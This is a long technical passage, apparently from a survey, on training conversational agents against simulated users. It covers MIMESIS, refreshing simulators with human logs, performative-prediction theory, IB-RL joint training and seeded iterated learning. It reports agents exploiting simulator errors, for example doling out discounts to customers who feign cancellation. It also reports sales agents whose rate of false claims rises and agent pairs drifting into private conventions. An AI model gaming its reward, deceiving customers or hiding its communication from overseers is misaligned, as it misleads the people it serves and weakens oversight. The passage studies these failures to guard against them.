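| What the user asks for | Adds requirements after progress; keeps asking for something impossible; switches goals abruptly; adds restrictions that rule out the proposed solution; packs too much into one request |
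| How the user treats the assistant | Shows impatience without saying what is wrong; abandons an unresolved request; belittles the assistant or acts entitled |

The unstated standard was the most common, with 285 instances, followed by added requirements with 94. Few of these users were trying to be difficult; a user may discover a preference only after seeing an answer that violates it.

To teach the behaviors, the researchers reversed the usual arrangement, so that the simulator learned while a customer-support agent stayed frozen. Each practice conversation assigned the simulator one behavior, except for a third of them, which assigned none. A judge then scored from 0 to 1 how clearly the behavior appeared (e), how well it was timed (p), how natural the conversation was (n) and how consistent it was with the facts (c):

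reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

A customer who shows the behavior clearly and naturally but at the wrong moment gets a reward of (2 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behavior instead of acting it out. The larger model did this in 41% of its first conversations, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". These announcements largely stopped within 50 steps. Practicing the 13 behaviors raised the simulator's similarity to people on τ-bench from 73.9 to 80.2 out of 100, and the simulator stayed cooperative when it had no behavior to act out.

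Phan and colleagues also wanted tasks to be as hard with the simulator as with people. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the purpose-built simulators they tested came within 10.3 points of the 63.6% success rate they give for people, while frontier models acting as simulators were off by about 20. But 63.6% is also the human result in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which used the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from there, part of the 20-point gap comes from the newer agent. When GPT-5.2 was the agent with both people and simulators, the largest gap was 14.2 points. People might also succeed more often with GPT-5.5, and then a simulator that reproduces 63.6% would make the tasks too hard.

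### What the agent gained

The researchers then froze the 9-billion-parameter simulator and trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with it for 100 steps, or 51,200 conversations. They trained a second agent the same way, with GPT-5.5 as the user. The table starts with the second agent's average score across the eight *UserRL* environments, three of which neither agent had trained in. The other columns show how many points higher the agent trained with MIMESIS scored, and how many more points coaching, an additional method, added. None of the nine test users had played the user in training.

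| Test user | Score after training with GPT-5.5 | Added by MIMESIS | Added by coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | +4.6 | +0.2 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.7 | +4.3 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| HumanLM-8B | 27.0 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.5 | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Osim-8B | 25.7 | +3.6 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.6 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
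| Average | 26.1 | +3.4 | +1.6 |

Training with MIMESIS instead of GPT-5.5 raised the agent's score with every test user, by 3.4 points on average. The untrained agent scored 19.5 with Ditto-8B and 19.8 with Osim-8B. Training with GPT-5.5 raised those scores by 8.1 and 5.8 points, and training with MIMESIS raised them by 10.2 and 9.4. Osim-8B is not a fully independent test, because MIMESIS learned from some of the Osim project's data and tasks, but the advantage of MIMESIS with that user was about average.

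Coaching gets more from the same frozen simulator by using its private thoughts. After each exchange, a coaching model reads the simulator's thought and next message, and writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent then reads the note and rescores the reply the agent actually gave, token by token. Let Δ be the change in a token's log-probability when the copy has the note. The token's weight in an additional training term is:

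g = 1 / (1 + exp(−5Δ))

A token gets a weight of 0.5 if the note doesn't change its log-probability. The weight is 0.73 if the note raises the log-probability by 0.2, and 0.27 if the note lowers it by 0.2. The agent therefore learns which parts of a reply helped, whereas the ordinary reward covers the whole conversation. Coaching added 1.6 points on average. The agent doesn't need the notes after deployment. However, the notes reflect the thoughts of a simulated user, so they can pass its errors on to the agent.

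### Why nine simulators can't replace people

All nine test users were language models, and *Wrong Together* (2026), which studies simulated survey populations, points out that models may agree because they share an error. Write sᵢ for an agent's measured gain with simulator i, and g for its gain with people:

sᵢ = g + b + eᵢ

Here b is the error that all the simulators share and eᵢ is the error specific to simulator i. If the specific errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3 points, their average over nine simulators has a standard deviation of 1 point. Adding simulators does not change b.

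Comparing two agents removes b if b raises both scores equally. With MIMESIS and GPT-5.5, the test users may have been too cooperative and raised both agents' scores by about the same amount, in which case the 3.4-point difference would be about right. But if one agent relies more on customers who volunteer everything, part of the error remains in the comparison.

The nine-simulator result is therefore good evidence that the agent hasn't merely adapted to MIMESIS, but weaker evidence that people would prefer it. The human studies by Yu and colleagues and by Chopra and colleagues test people's preferences more directly. People can also disagree with simulators. Suh and colleagues found that people had no detectable preference for an agent that had gained 20 points with its training simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends that developers compare agents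 broadly with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If people rank the agents differently than the simulators do, the developer should trust the people's ranking.

### Adaptation and ageing data

Better sampling makes the simulated user's behavior more varied. Well-fitted personas or human data do this too, and they also make the simulated user less cooperative. But none of these methods makes the simulated user learn from one session to the next.

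A developer who can foresee how users will adapt to the agent can build that adaptation into the simulator before freezing it. For the shop whose agent gives £20 to anyone who threatens to cancel, the developer could make 40% of simulated customers, rather than 5%, threaten to cancel when they would stay anyway. The discount then costs an average of £8 per conversation in training too, without saving any more sales, so the agent has reason to offer it less freely. This works only for tricks the developer has thought of, and the 40% is a guess until real customers have used the agent.

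Human data also goes out of date. The conversations behind MIMESIS show what people asked for and how they treated assistants at the time the data was collected. Personas can change a simulated customer's patience or tone, but they don't add requests that nobody had made yet. If a shop starts selling coffee by subscription, customers will want to pause deliveries or split an order between two addresses. The developer can write the new rules into the prompt, but only newer conversations will show how customers phrase these requests and what they misunderstand.

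## Refitting the simulator to new human data between training rounds

A refresh refits a frozen simulator to newer conversations while the agent's training pauses. Suh and colleagues suggest refitting but did not test it, and they point out that it brings back the cost of human data that simulation was meant to avoid.

### One refresh, step by step

1. The developer saves the current agent and lets a limited number of people use it, either a small share of real customers or recruited testers. Some of them should get a different version, such as the previous release, because logs only show how people react to things an agent actually did.
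2. The developer labels each conversation with the agent's version and the number of earlier sessions the person has had. Some people's conversations go into a test set. Splitting by person, as Suh and colleagues did, keeps anyone's habits from appearing in both training and test data.
3. The developer refits the simulator, starting from a checkpoint that has learned only from human messages. Starting from an assistant model would bring back the assistant's habits, and starting from the latest simulator would carry over errors from earlier refreshes.
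4. The developer freezes the new simulator and measures the agent's score with it before any more training. The reward curve will jump at this point because the partner has changed, so later gains have to be counted from the new baseline.
5. The agent resumes training from its saved checkpoint.
6. The old simulator stays in the set of test partners. It still represents people who have never met the agent, so a falling score with it suggests that the agent is getting worse at serving newcomers.

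The training mix at step 3 should include a sample of the old logs, not all of them. Suppose a pilot yields 500 conversations and the original simulator was trained on 269,000. If all of them are pooled, the new ones make up 0.2% of the data and have almost no effect. Raising their share to 20% by repetition would mean showing each one about 134 times, and the simulator would memorize them. Because the checkpoint has already been trained on the old logs, a sample of 2,000 is enough to keep it from forgetting them, and the 500 new conversations then make up 20% of the mix without repetition.

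### Why refitting does not bring back drift by itself

Joint training causes drift through a reward that both sides share. A refit has no reward in it. It looks for the weights φ that make the human messages in the logs most likely:

maximize Σ log u( xₜ₊₁ | c, Hₜ, yₜ ; φ )

The sum is over messages that people wrote. In the hotel example, real guests say "Lovely" whatever their budget, so a simulator refitted to their messages will too. The logs can still introduce errors into the simulator in four ways.

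There may be too few new human logs to refit the simulator well. A simulator refitted to a small pilot can pick up quirks of that sample, such as one talkative tester's favorite phrase, and the agent then trains on that phrase thousands of times. If the simulator predicts the new training logs much better than the new logs held out for testing, it has memorized the training logs.

**The agent's own text can end up in the user's messages.** People paste an assistant's draft back and ask for changes, and some let another chatbot write for them. A simulator trained on such messages learns to sound like an assistant. Suh and colleagues removed conversations whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence found more than 100 times in the collection, which cut 474,405 English conversations to 301,396. This filter removes prompts that many people copied but misses a paragraph pasted once.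 The developer can look for such paragraphs by comparing each user message with the agent's earlier messages, and leave the matching passages out of the refit.

**The users who stay differ from the users who arrive.** Suppose that half of 200 new users are impatient, and 70 of those 100 give up after one session. The next month's logs cover 30 impatient users and 100 patient ones, so the impatient share falls from 50% to 23%. A simulator refitted to those logs is more patient, so the agent learns that long conversations are fine, and more impatient users leave. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) mentions recommender systems that changed both who their users were and how those users behaved. The developer can counter this by keeping abandoned conversations in the data and weighting the logs to match the mix of users who arrive.

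**People may have learned the agent's conventions.** If regular guests discover that "Lovely" gets them a cheap room, they will say it for that reason, and it will appear in the logs as ordinary human speech. That is accurate for those guests, but a newcomer who gets the wrong room has still suffered from drift. Step 2 therefore records the number of earlier sessions, which the simulator can take as an input to play newcomers and regulars differently.

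### An early version from 2018

*Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a cinema-booking agent whose simulated user was updated continually. After each conversation with a user, the agent learned from the exchange, and then the simulated user learned from that user's replies. The agent then practiced with the simulated user several times before its next real conversation. The simulated user was a small neural network that chose actions such as "request the start time" instead of writing sentences. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this alternation from joint training, and *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (2024) builds on the alternating method.

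Another version in the experiment used a simulated user that was trained on 280 human conversations and then frozen. The table gives the percentage of successful bookings after 100, 200 and 300 rounds. The two versions with a simulated user had ten practice conversations per round.

| Training | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated practice | 42.6 | 53.1 | 64.8 |
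| Frozen simulated user | 58.8 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| Updated simulated user | 66.2 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Ten times as many real conversations | 79.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 |

A frozen simulated user can help an agent at first but hurt its performance later. Practice with the simulator added 16 points early on but nothing by round 300. An agent with only five practice conversations per round reached 68.6%, and more practice led to worse results.

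The "real" user in this experiment was a rule-based program, but the frozen network had been trained on data from people. It was therefore a poor model of that user from the start, as well as going out of date, so the 14-point difference probably overstates the value of refreshing. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with human users. After 200 rounds, the agent with the updated simulated user reached 73.3%, and the agent without simulated practice reached 45.5%. They did not test the frozen version with people.

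### Choosing which conversations to collect

A pilot with the current agent mostly produces the conversations that this agent prefers, but the agent may next exploit the simulator's errors somewhere else. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat the fitting of a simulator as a game. One player picks the agent whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in reality, and the other adjusts the simulator to make that largest difference as small as possible:

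minimize over simulators: max over agents of | value in reality − value in the simulator |

Searching all possible agents directly is impractical. However, the largest difference is provably at most a constant times the best score of an *error-seeking agent*, which acts in the real environment and whose reward at each step is the simulator's error. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train such an agent. The method repeatedly estimates where the simulator is wrong, sends the error-seeking agent there to collect data, and refits the simulator.

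The tests used simulated robots and similar control tasks, without human users or language. In five tasks, the original data contained little from the regions where small errors matter most, such as the moment a foot touches the ground. The method cut the simulator's error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, but in the pendulum task it also raised the average error over all regions from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison simulator learned only from the original data, so the reduction reflects the combined effect of new data and good targeting.

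A second experiment separates the two better. Both methods got a million steps in the real environment, but one collected data with an error-seeking agent and the other with an agent that pursued the task reward. The researchers then trained new agents entirely inside each simulator. The new agents came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks when the simulator was built from error-seeking data, but failed in three when it was built from reward-seeking data. The two methods also fitted their simulators differently, so targeting may not explain the whole difference.

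New data helped less when hard cases were weighted too heavily. In a one-legged hopping task, the error in the sensitive regions was 0.140 without new data. With new data, it fell to 0.077 when a hard example could count up to three times as much as an ordinary one, but only to 0.119 when the limit was ten times.

A developer can't send an agent that looks for the simulator's errors to real customers, because it would deliberately steer them into strange conversations. Paid testers can supply the data instead. The developer picks conversation histories for which several simulators predict different replies, asks the testers to write the next message, and adds their messages to the refitting data with a moderate weight. Because testers have less at stake than customers, their messages are better evidence of what people would say than of whether they would pay.

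### Refitting against a detector

Fine-tuning on new logs can also make a simulator repetitive. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned simulated users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, on up to 160,000 real sessions. When the training data grew from 40,000 sessions to 160,000, the share of three-word sequences in a session that were not repeats fell from 0.907 to 0.867. The share for real users was 0.965.

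DIAL corrects this with a second model, the discriminator, that learns to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Each round has four steps. The simulator generates sessions, and a new discriminator learns to distinguish them from real sessions. The program then finds the two messages in each session that did most to give the simulator away, and samples eight alternatives for each. Finally, the simulator learns to prefer the most convincing alternative over the least convincing one. With pₜ as the discriminator's probability that the session is real after message t, the message's score is:

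rₜ = log( pₜ / (1 − pₜ) ) − log( pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁) )

A message that raises the probability from 50% to 80% scores log 4, or about 1.39. The program keeps a pair only if the preferred message scores above zero and the other scores below zero.

The table shows three rounds. The first column is how often annotators picked the real session when shown it beside a simulated one, so 50% is chance. The next two columns compare the chatbot's failures with simulated users to its failures with real users, across 14 versions of the chatbot. The second column is the correlation between the failure rates, and the third is the distance between the mixes of failure types, where 0 means identical.

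| Simulator | Real session identified | Correlation of failure rates | Difference in failure types | Three-word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 67% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.867 |
| After round 1 | 64% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.944 |
| After round 2 | 56% | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.937 |
| After round 3 | 55% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.948 |

The simulator became harder to detect and better at revealing the chatbot's faults, but the samples are small. Each percentage comes from 100 pairs of sessions that the company's own staff judged, and the correlation is imprecise because it covers only 14 chatbots.

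Here the simulator is rewarded for resembling people, regardless of whether the agent succeeds. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier simulator that was rewarded for task success, which encouraged it to be compliant. In a separate test on travel and restaurant bookings, the simulated success rate fell from 98.3% to 93.0% over three rounds while the simulator's language became more like people's. The researchers suggest that the simulator had become less compliant, although the scoring did not check whether the bookings were correct.

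DIAL also reproduces some of the ways people adjust to a chatbot. Real users scored 0.714 on an index of how closely their use of small words, such as pronouns and articles, matched Ash's. The fine-tuned simulator scored 0.699, rising to 0.715 after three rounds. Any two English speakers use these words somewhat alike, so the index doesn't show how far people had moved toward Ash. But a faithful simulator will copy whatever movement there is, and repeated refreshes will track it over time.

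Zhu and colleagues used DIAL to test chatbots and left training agents against the simulator to future work.

### Whether repeated refreshes settle down

After a refresh, the agent changes, users respond to the new agent, and the simulator is out of date again. An invented example shows what can happen. Let a be a shop agent's average discount in tens of pounds, and b the number of times the average customer haggles. Customers haggle once anyway, and more if they have come to expect discounts. The agent, trained with customers who haggle b times, settles on a discount in proportion:

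b = 1 + 0.5a

a = 0.8b

The original simulator is fitted to customers who had never received a discount, so b = 1 and the agent learns a = 0.80, or £8. Real customers then haggle 1 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.4 times. Refitting the simulator to them and retraining the agent gives a = 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. The next two refreshes give 1.25 and 1.30, and a approaches 1.33, where the agent and its customers no longer change each other. Each refresh multiplies the remaining distance by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so five refreshes remove 99% of it.

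If customers react three times as strongly, with b = 1 + 1.5a, the product of the slopes is 1.2. The discounts are then 0.80, 1.76, 2.91 and 4.29, and each refresh changes the discount by more than the one before.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved a general version of this for models whose predictions change the data they will later see. Their example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest and thereby makes them more likely to default. Let D(θ) be the data that results from deploying a model with weights θ, and G(θ) the best model for that data. Then:

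‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here ε limits how far the data moves when the model moves by one unit, and β/γ limits how far the best model moves when the data moves by one unit. In that ratio, β is the fastest the slope of the training loss can change, and γ is the least the loss curves upward around its minimum. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge and may alternate forever. For example, an agent that checks receipts only when fraud is common will stop checking when fraud disappears and start again when fraud returns.

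When each round uses a finite amount of new data, the theorem applies only if εβ/γ is below one half, and it guarantees only that retraining gets near the stable point. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the theorem is useless for deciding how many conversations to collect.

Mandal and colleagues extended the result to reinforcement learning, where the agent's behavior changes both the rewards and what happens next. They add a penalty of strength λ that discourages the agent from concentrating on a few situations and actions, so it reacts less sharply when users change. Retraining converges if:

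λ > 12 · S^1.5 · (2εᵣ + 5S·εₚ) / (1 − d)⁴

S is the number of possible states, εᵣ and εₚ measure how strongly the rewards and the transitions react to the agent, and d is the discount factor, the weight of each reward relative to the one before. With ten states, d = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to exceed about 2 million, which would far outweigh any ordinary reward. A conversation has far more than ten states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) removes the dependence on the number of states for environments with a simple linear structure, which conversations don't have.

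Developers can't check these conditions for a language model, but they can watch for the behavior the theory predicts. After each refresh, they can record quantities such as the average discount, the number of turns and the share of users who object. In the toy example, the changes in the discount shrink from 0.32 to 0.13 to 0.05. If the changes grow instead, more refreshes will not help.

Keeping a fixed share of the original logs in every refit can stop the growth, but it makes the simulator less accurate. Suppose half the data in the diverging example always comes from the original customers. The simulator then has b = 1 + 0.75a, the product falls to 0.6, and the discount settles at 2.0. At that discount, the simulated customers haggle 2.5 times and the real ones 4 times. A penalty that keeps the agent close to its starting model avoids this mismatch, because it weakens the agent's reaction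 and leaves the simulator accurate. Moving only part of the way each time would slow the divergence without stopping it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the result of retraining can also depend on where it started.

### Stable does not mean good

At the stable point, the agent is the best one for the users it has produced, but another agent might have produced better users. A small example from Mandal and colleagues fits the airline agent whose tip saves customers time on later visits. Suppose the agent gives the tip in a fraction θ of conversations. A conversation with the tip earns 0.5 − 0.2θ, because many customers have heard it before. A conversation without it earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, because more customers already know what to do.

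If the agent gives the tip a quarter of the time, it earns 0.45 with the tip and 0.55 without, or 0.525 on average. A simulator refitted to these customers correctly predicts that the agent earns more without the tip, so the retrained agent drops it. The customers' knowledge then fades, and every conversation earns 0.5. Further refreshes would not change the agent, even though both sides were better off before.

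The loss is small when users react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and best models is at most proportional to ε. When users react more strongly, the loss can be severe, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a method that aims for the best policy, and notes that earlier work on reinforcement learning aimed only for stable ones. For a deployed agent, the practical safeguard is to compare different agents over several sessions with the same people, because a refreshed simulator describes only how users behave after adapting to the current agent.

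### When to refresh

None of the studies described here compares refresh intervals on real users, so the choice rests on indirect evidence and arithmetic.

A developer can refit the simulator when either of two measurements worsens. The first is the agent's scores with held-out partners, which should ideally include people in a small, regular test because held-out simulators also become outdated. The second is the simulator's error on new logs. For example, a developer might refit when perplexity on this month's human messages is 10% higher than it was at the last refit. The comparison should cover the same kinds of request, because a run of unusual orders also raises perplexity. The error on new logs usually gives the earlier warning, but it can rise for reasons that don't affect the agent, such as new slang. The agent's scores measure its performance more directly, but they may fall only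 after the outdated simulator has already made the agent worse.

Collecting human data only when a trigger fires is meant to avoid spending money while nothing has changed, but triggers also produce false alarms. If errors in different weeks are independent, a weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, and requiring two alarms in a row reduces the expected number of false alarms from 2.6 a year to about 0.13.

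A fixed schedule is easier to budget for and catches slow changes that never cross a threshold, but it can force a refresh when there are too few new logs or when nothing has changed. Suh and colleagues' test with later conversations suggests that older logs can still be good enough for a general assistant. That result is weaker evidence for a shop whose regular customers are learning how to get discounts.

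Users also need time to react. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) proves that retraining can still converge when the environment adjusts gradually, under conditions similar to Mandal and colleagues'. But a simulator refitted in the first week after a release models people who are still getting used to the new agent. In the shop example, if customers had moved only halfway from 1 haggling attempt to 1.4, the refreshed agent would settle on a discount of £9.60 instead of £11.20.

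A reasonable policy is to check the triggers every week and refresh after two alarms in a row, provided there are enough new logs to fit and test a simulator. A review every six months can catch slow changes. The developer should also refresh, without waiting for an alarm, when a product change creates new requests, as with the coffee subscriptions. A pilot with recruited testers can supply the first conversations before launch, and logs from real customers can replace them a month or two later.

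## Letting the simulator learn during training, under limits

A refreshed simulator stays frozen until the next refresh, which gives the agent time to find and exploit its new errors. A partial update lets the simulator change while the agent trains. If the simulated customer stops giving in to a trick soon after the agent discovers it, the agent has to find a better approach. Partial updates need limits because the agent and simulator could develop a private language, which is why developers froze the simulator in the first place.

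### Five limits

In joint training, each step changes both sets of weights:

θ ← θ + a · ∇J_agent

φ ← φ + b · ∇( J_sim − κ · D )

Here a and b are the learning rates, and J_sim is the simulator's expected reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulator and a reference model, such as its own starting checkpoint, and κ sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence. Freezing the simulator means setting b = 0. Unrestricted joint training on a shared reward means setting J_sim = J_agent and κ = 0.

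Between freezing the simulator and letting it learn freely, a developer can limit its reward, how fast it changes, which partner it trains with, how far it can move from its starting point, or which part of it can change. Each limit works differently against the convention in the hotel example, where "Lovely" came to mean a budget under £80.

- With a separate reward, the simulated guest earns points for behaving like a guest, whether or not it gets the right room. It gains nothing by saying "Lovely" only when its budget is low.
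- With a slower rate, the agent practices with a nearly fixed guest. The convention can still form, but it takes longer.
- With earlier partners, the agent sometimes meets old copies of the guest that say "Lovely" whatever their budget, so guessing from the word keeps failing.
- With a limit on distance, the guest pays a penalty for using "Lovely" in a different pattern from the reference model.
- With a limit on which part may change, training can alter what the guest asks for but not how it phrases the request.

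### A sales agent and a customer that both learn

IB-RL (isolated bilateral reinforcement learning) combines the first four limits. Wang and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In the telesales task, the agent phones a potential car buyer and tries to get permission to add them on the messaging app WeChat. The agent doesn't know the buyer's budget or concerns. The other task is the game from Lewis and colleagues' 2017 experiment, in which two negotiators divide books, hats and balls.

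One round of telesales training works like this:

1. The program chooses which versions of the two models will talk. With probability 0.7, both current versions meet. With probability 0.2, the agent practices with an earlier customer, and with probability 0.1, the customer practices with an earlier agent.
2. The models hold four conversations for each customer profile.
3. A judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gives each conversation two scores. The agent's score depends mostly on the outcome. The customer's score depends on whether it behaved realistically and made sensible decisions, so it gains nothing by saying yes.
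4. The program computes each side's advantages from that side's scores alone and applies them only to the words that side wrote. Words from earlier versions of either model don't affect the update.
5. The agent's weights change at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The customer's change half as often, at 10⁻⁷. Both models pay a small penalty for moving away from their starting checkpoints.

If the updates are otherwise alike, the customer moves about a twentieth as far as the agent. The customer's starting checkpoint came from the 50,000 real sales calls, so the penalty also keeps it near human behavior. The negotiators both started from a general language model, so they had no comparable starting point to keep them near human behavior. Each negotiator's reward was the value of the items it received, or zero if there was no deal.

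The agent's and customer's advantages have to be computed separately. Suppose two conversations earn the agent 0.2 and 0.4, and the customer 0.8 and 0.9. If the program normalizes each side's scores separately, the agent's better conversation gets an advantage of +1. If it pools all four scores, the mean is 0.575 and that conversation gets −0.61, so training makes it less likely. The sales agent that Wang and colleagues trained with pooled scores succeeded with 78.8% of customer profiles, compared with 89.6% for the full method.

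### Results in telesales

In the telesales test, GPT-5.5 played the customer for 500 profiles, with three calls to each. The headline figure counts a profile as a success if at least one call succeeds. The average per call in the table is calculated from the paper's figures for one, two and three successes. All the agents have 9 billion parameters.

| Customer during training | At least one success in three calls (%) | Average success per call (%) | False claims (%) |
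|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of real calls only) | 62.8 | 29.9 | 2.5 |
| Frozen, fine-tuned on real calls | 78.8 | 42.9 | 13.5 |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6 | 52.9 | 9.9 |
| Three frozen frontier models | 64.2 | 31.5 | 8.5 |
| Learning (IB-RL) | 89.6 | 58.9 | 8.5 |

The learning customer beat the best frozen one by 5 points on the headline measure and by 6 points per call. It beat the frozen fine-tuned customer by 16 points per call. This second comparison is more informative about freezing, because the learning customer began as a model of the same size fitted to the same kind of calls.

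The agent did much worse when the researchers removed limits. The agent trained on a shared reward succeeded with only 38.0% of profiles, down from 62.8% before reinforcement learning, and made false claims 23.9% of the time. In another run, the researchers removed both the earlier partners and the slower customer updates. The agent's reward began to fall after about 25 rounds as its replies turned into repetitive templates, and the researchers stopped the run at round 39 of 90. They didn't remove these two limits separately, so either one alone might have been enough. They also didn't test the method without the distance penalty.

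The result has a few weaknesses. No real customers took part. GPT-5.5 shared no weights or prompts with the training customer, but the two had a similar design. Both kept numerical scores for willingness and patience and chose each reply's action from a fixed list. The significance tests account for variation between customer profiles but not between training runs.

The smaller agents succeeded more often but also made more false claims. With 4 billion parameters, IB-RL raised success from 37.2% for the best frozen customer to 53.4%, but false claims rose from 9.7% to 28.6%. A simulated customer that can't check what the agent says about a car may reward a confident false claim as readily as a true one.

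The researchers also tested the agent against the original fine-tuned customer throughout training. The agent's success rate rose and then fell, whereas that of the agent trained with a frozen customer rose and levelled off. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the first agent was adapting to its changing partner instead of memorizing a fixed one. But the original customer was the one fitted most directly to real calls, so the decline could also mean that the agent and its partner were moving away from how people behave. The good results with GPT-5.5 are evidence against that, but only a test with people could settle it.

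### Results in negotiation

The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. IB-RL produced two negotiators because both sides learned. GLM-5.2 was not used in training any of the negotiators.

| Negotiator | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With its training partner | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a frozen 9-billion-parameter model | 79.4 | 59.6 | 89.7 | 56.3 |
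| Trained with frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.4 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
| IB-RL, first side | 94.8 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 71.9 |
| IB-RL, second side | 92.9 | 92.7 | 97.4 | 70.6 |

With DeepSeek as the partner, the first IB-RL negotiator reached a deal 98.4% of the time. The best negotiator trained with a frozen partner reached one 86.4% of the time, despite the advantage of having trained with DeepSeek. The difference in earnings was smaller because the IB-RL negotiator's deals were on slightly worse terms. Counting failed negotiations as zero, it earned 57% of the value it would have had from owning everything, and the other negotiator earned 53%.

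The negotiator trained with DeepSeek did no worse with GLM-5.2, which it hadn't encountered in training, than with DeepSeek, so by that measure it hadn't overfitted. Wang and colleagues point to its 46.2% deal rate with a copy of itself, but this measures overfitting imperfectly because it also changes how difficult the partner is. Two copies of a stubborn negotiator may refuse each other's offers. Even without further training, DeepSeek reached a deal with itself only 75.3% of the time, compared with 84.4% with GLM-5.2.

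The same caution applies to the IB-RL pair, which agreed 97.4% of the time with each other but 71.3% on average with copies of themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to conventions the pair developed. If so, the conventions arose despite the limits. The limits did prevent the worst outcome, a language that only the pair could use, since both negotiators also did well with the two outside models.

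### Why three frozen customers did worse than one

The weakest reinforcement learning result in the telesales table came from training against a static pool of three frontier models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.5-122B. This is surprising because variety helped in earlier results. Zeng and colleagues' agent held up better when the simulator's wording varied more, Suh and colleagues' agents improved when the simulator used real openings and personas, and Yu and colleagues did well with a population of simulators.

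The pool-trained agent succeeded with 64.2% of profiles, up only slightly from 62.8% before training. It seems to have learned very little that carried over, which is a different problem from overfitting to one customer. Wang and colleagues suggest that what it learned from two of the models interfered with its strategy for the third. Its average reward was 0.41 with DeepSeek, but only 0.34 and 0.33 with the other two.

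The agent may also have had too little practice. It had 11,872 conversations with the three customers in a single pass through the data, or about four for each of the 3,000 training profiles. That is fewer than 4,000 conversations per customer, about a third of what an agent trained for equally long with one customer would have had.

The reports that favor variety describe different kinds of it. A higher temperature or a new persona changes how one simulator behaves. Yu and colleagues used a population of simulators that were also learning. Wang and colleagues' own method uses a pool of earlier versions of the same customer, which differ gradually from one another. Three unrelated frontier models may each respond to a different sales pitch, in which case the agent has to find out within a few turns which one works.

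One weak run is therefore no reason to avoid pools. A developer who tries a pool should log the reward for each partner separately, train until all the reward curves level off, and give more conversations to any partner with which the agent has stopped improving.

### Pulling a pair back toward human language

Seeded iterated learning, the remedy that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2020, lets a pair drift for a short time and then passes on only part of what it has learned. In their translation game, a writer turns French into English and a reader turns that into German. The writer resembles a simulated user, because it knows something that the reader has to find out from its messages. The method has five steps:

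1. Copy the current pair, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the quality of the German for 4,000 steps. Their English begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher writer translate a set of French sentences, and train the student writer to imitate these translations for only 200 steps.
4. Freeze the student writer and train the student reader for 300 steps, so that it gets used to the new English.
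5. Repeat from step 1 with the updated students.

The short imitation stage helps filter out oddities in the teacher's English, because a student with little time to learn first picks up patterns that recur in many sentences. After most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

The table compares this method with the alternatives. The first two columns are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how often an image-matching program, given the English message, picked the right picture out of 20.

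| Training | German | English | Right picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the game | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Writer frozen, reader trained | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Both trained without limits | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| Both trained, with human translations mixed in | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7 |

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its starting level. Freezing the writer also preserved its English, but the German score was about 6 points lower. Training both agents without limits recovered most of those points but ruined the English.

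Mixing in human translations worked almost as well and was slightly better at preserving meaning. It is also simpler, and a developer who has fitted a simulator to human logs already has the data. But someone has to choose how heavily to weight the human data. At five times the weight used in the table, the English improved a little more but the German fell to 24.6. The 22 people who compared the translations didn't clearly prefer either method.

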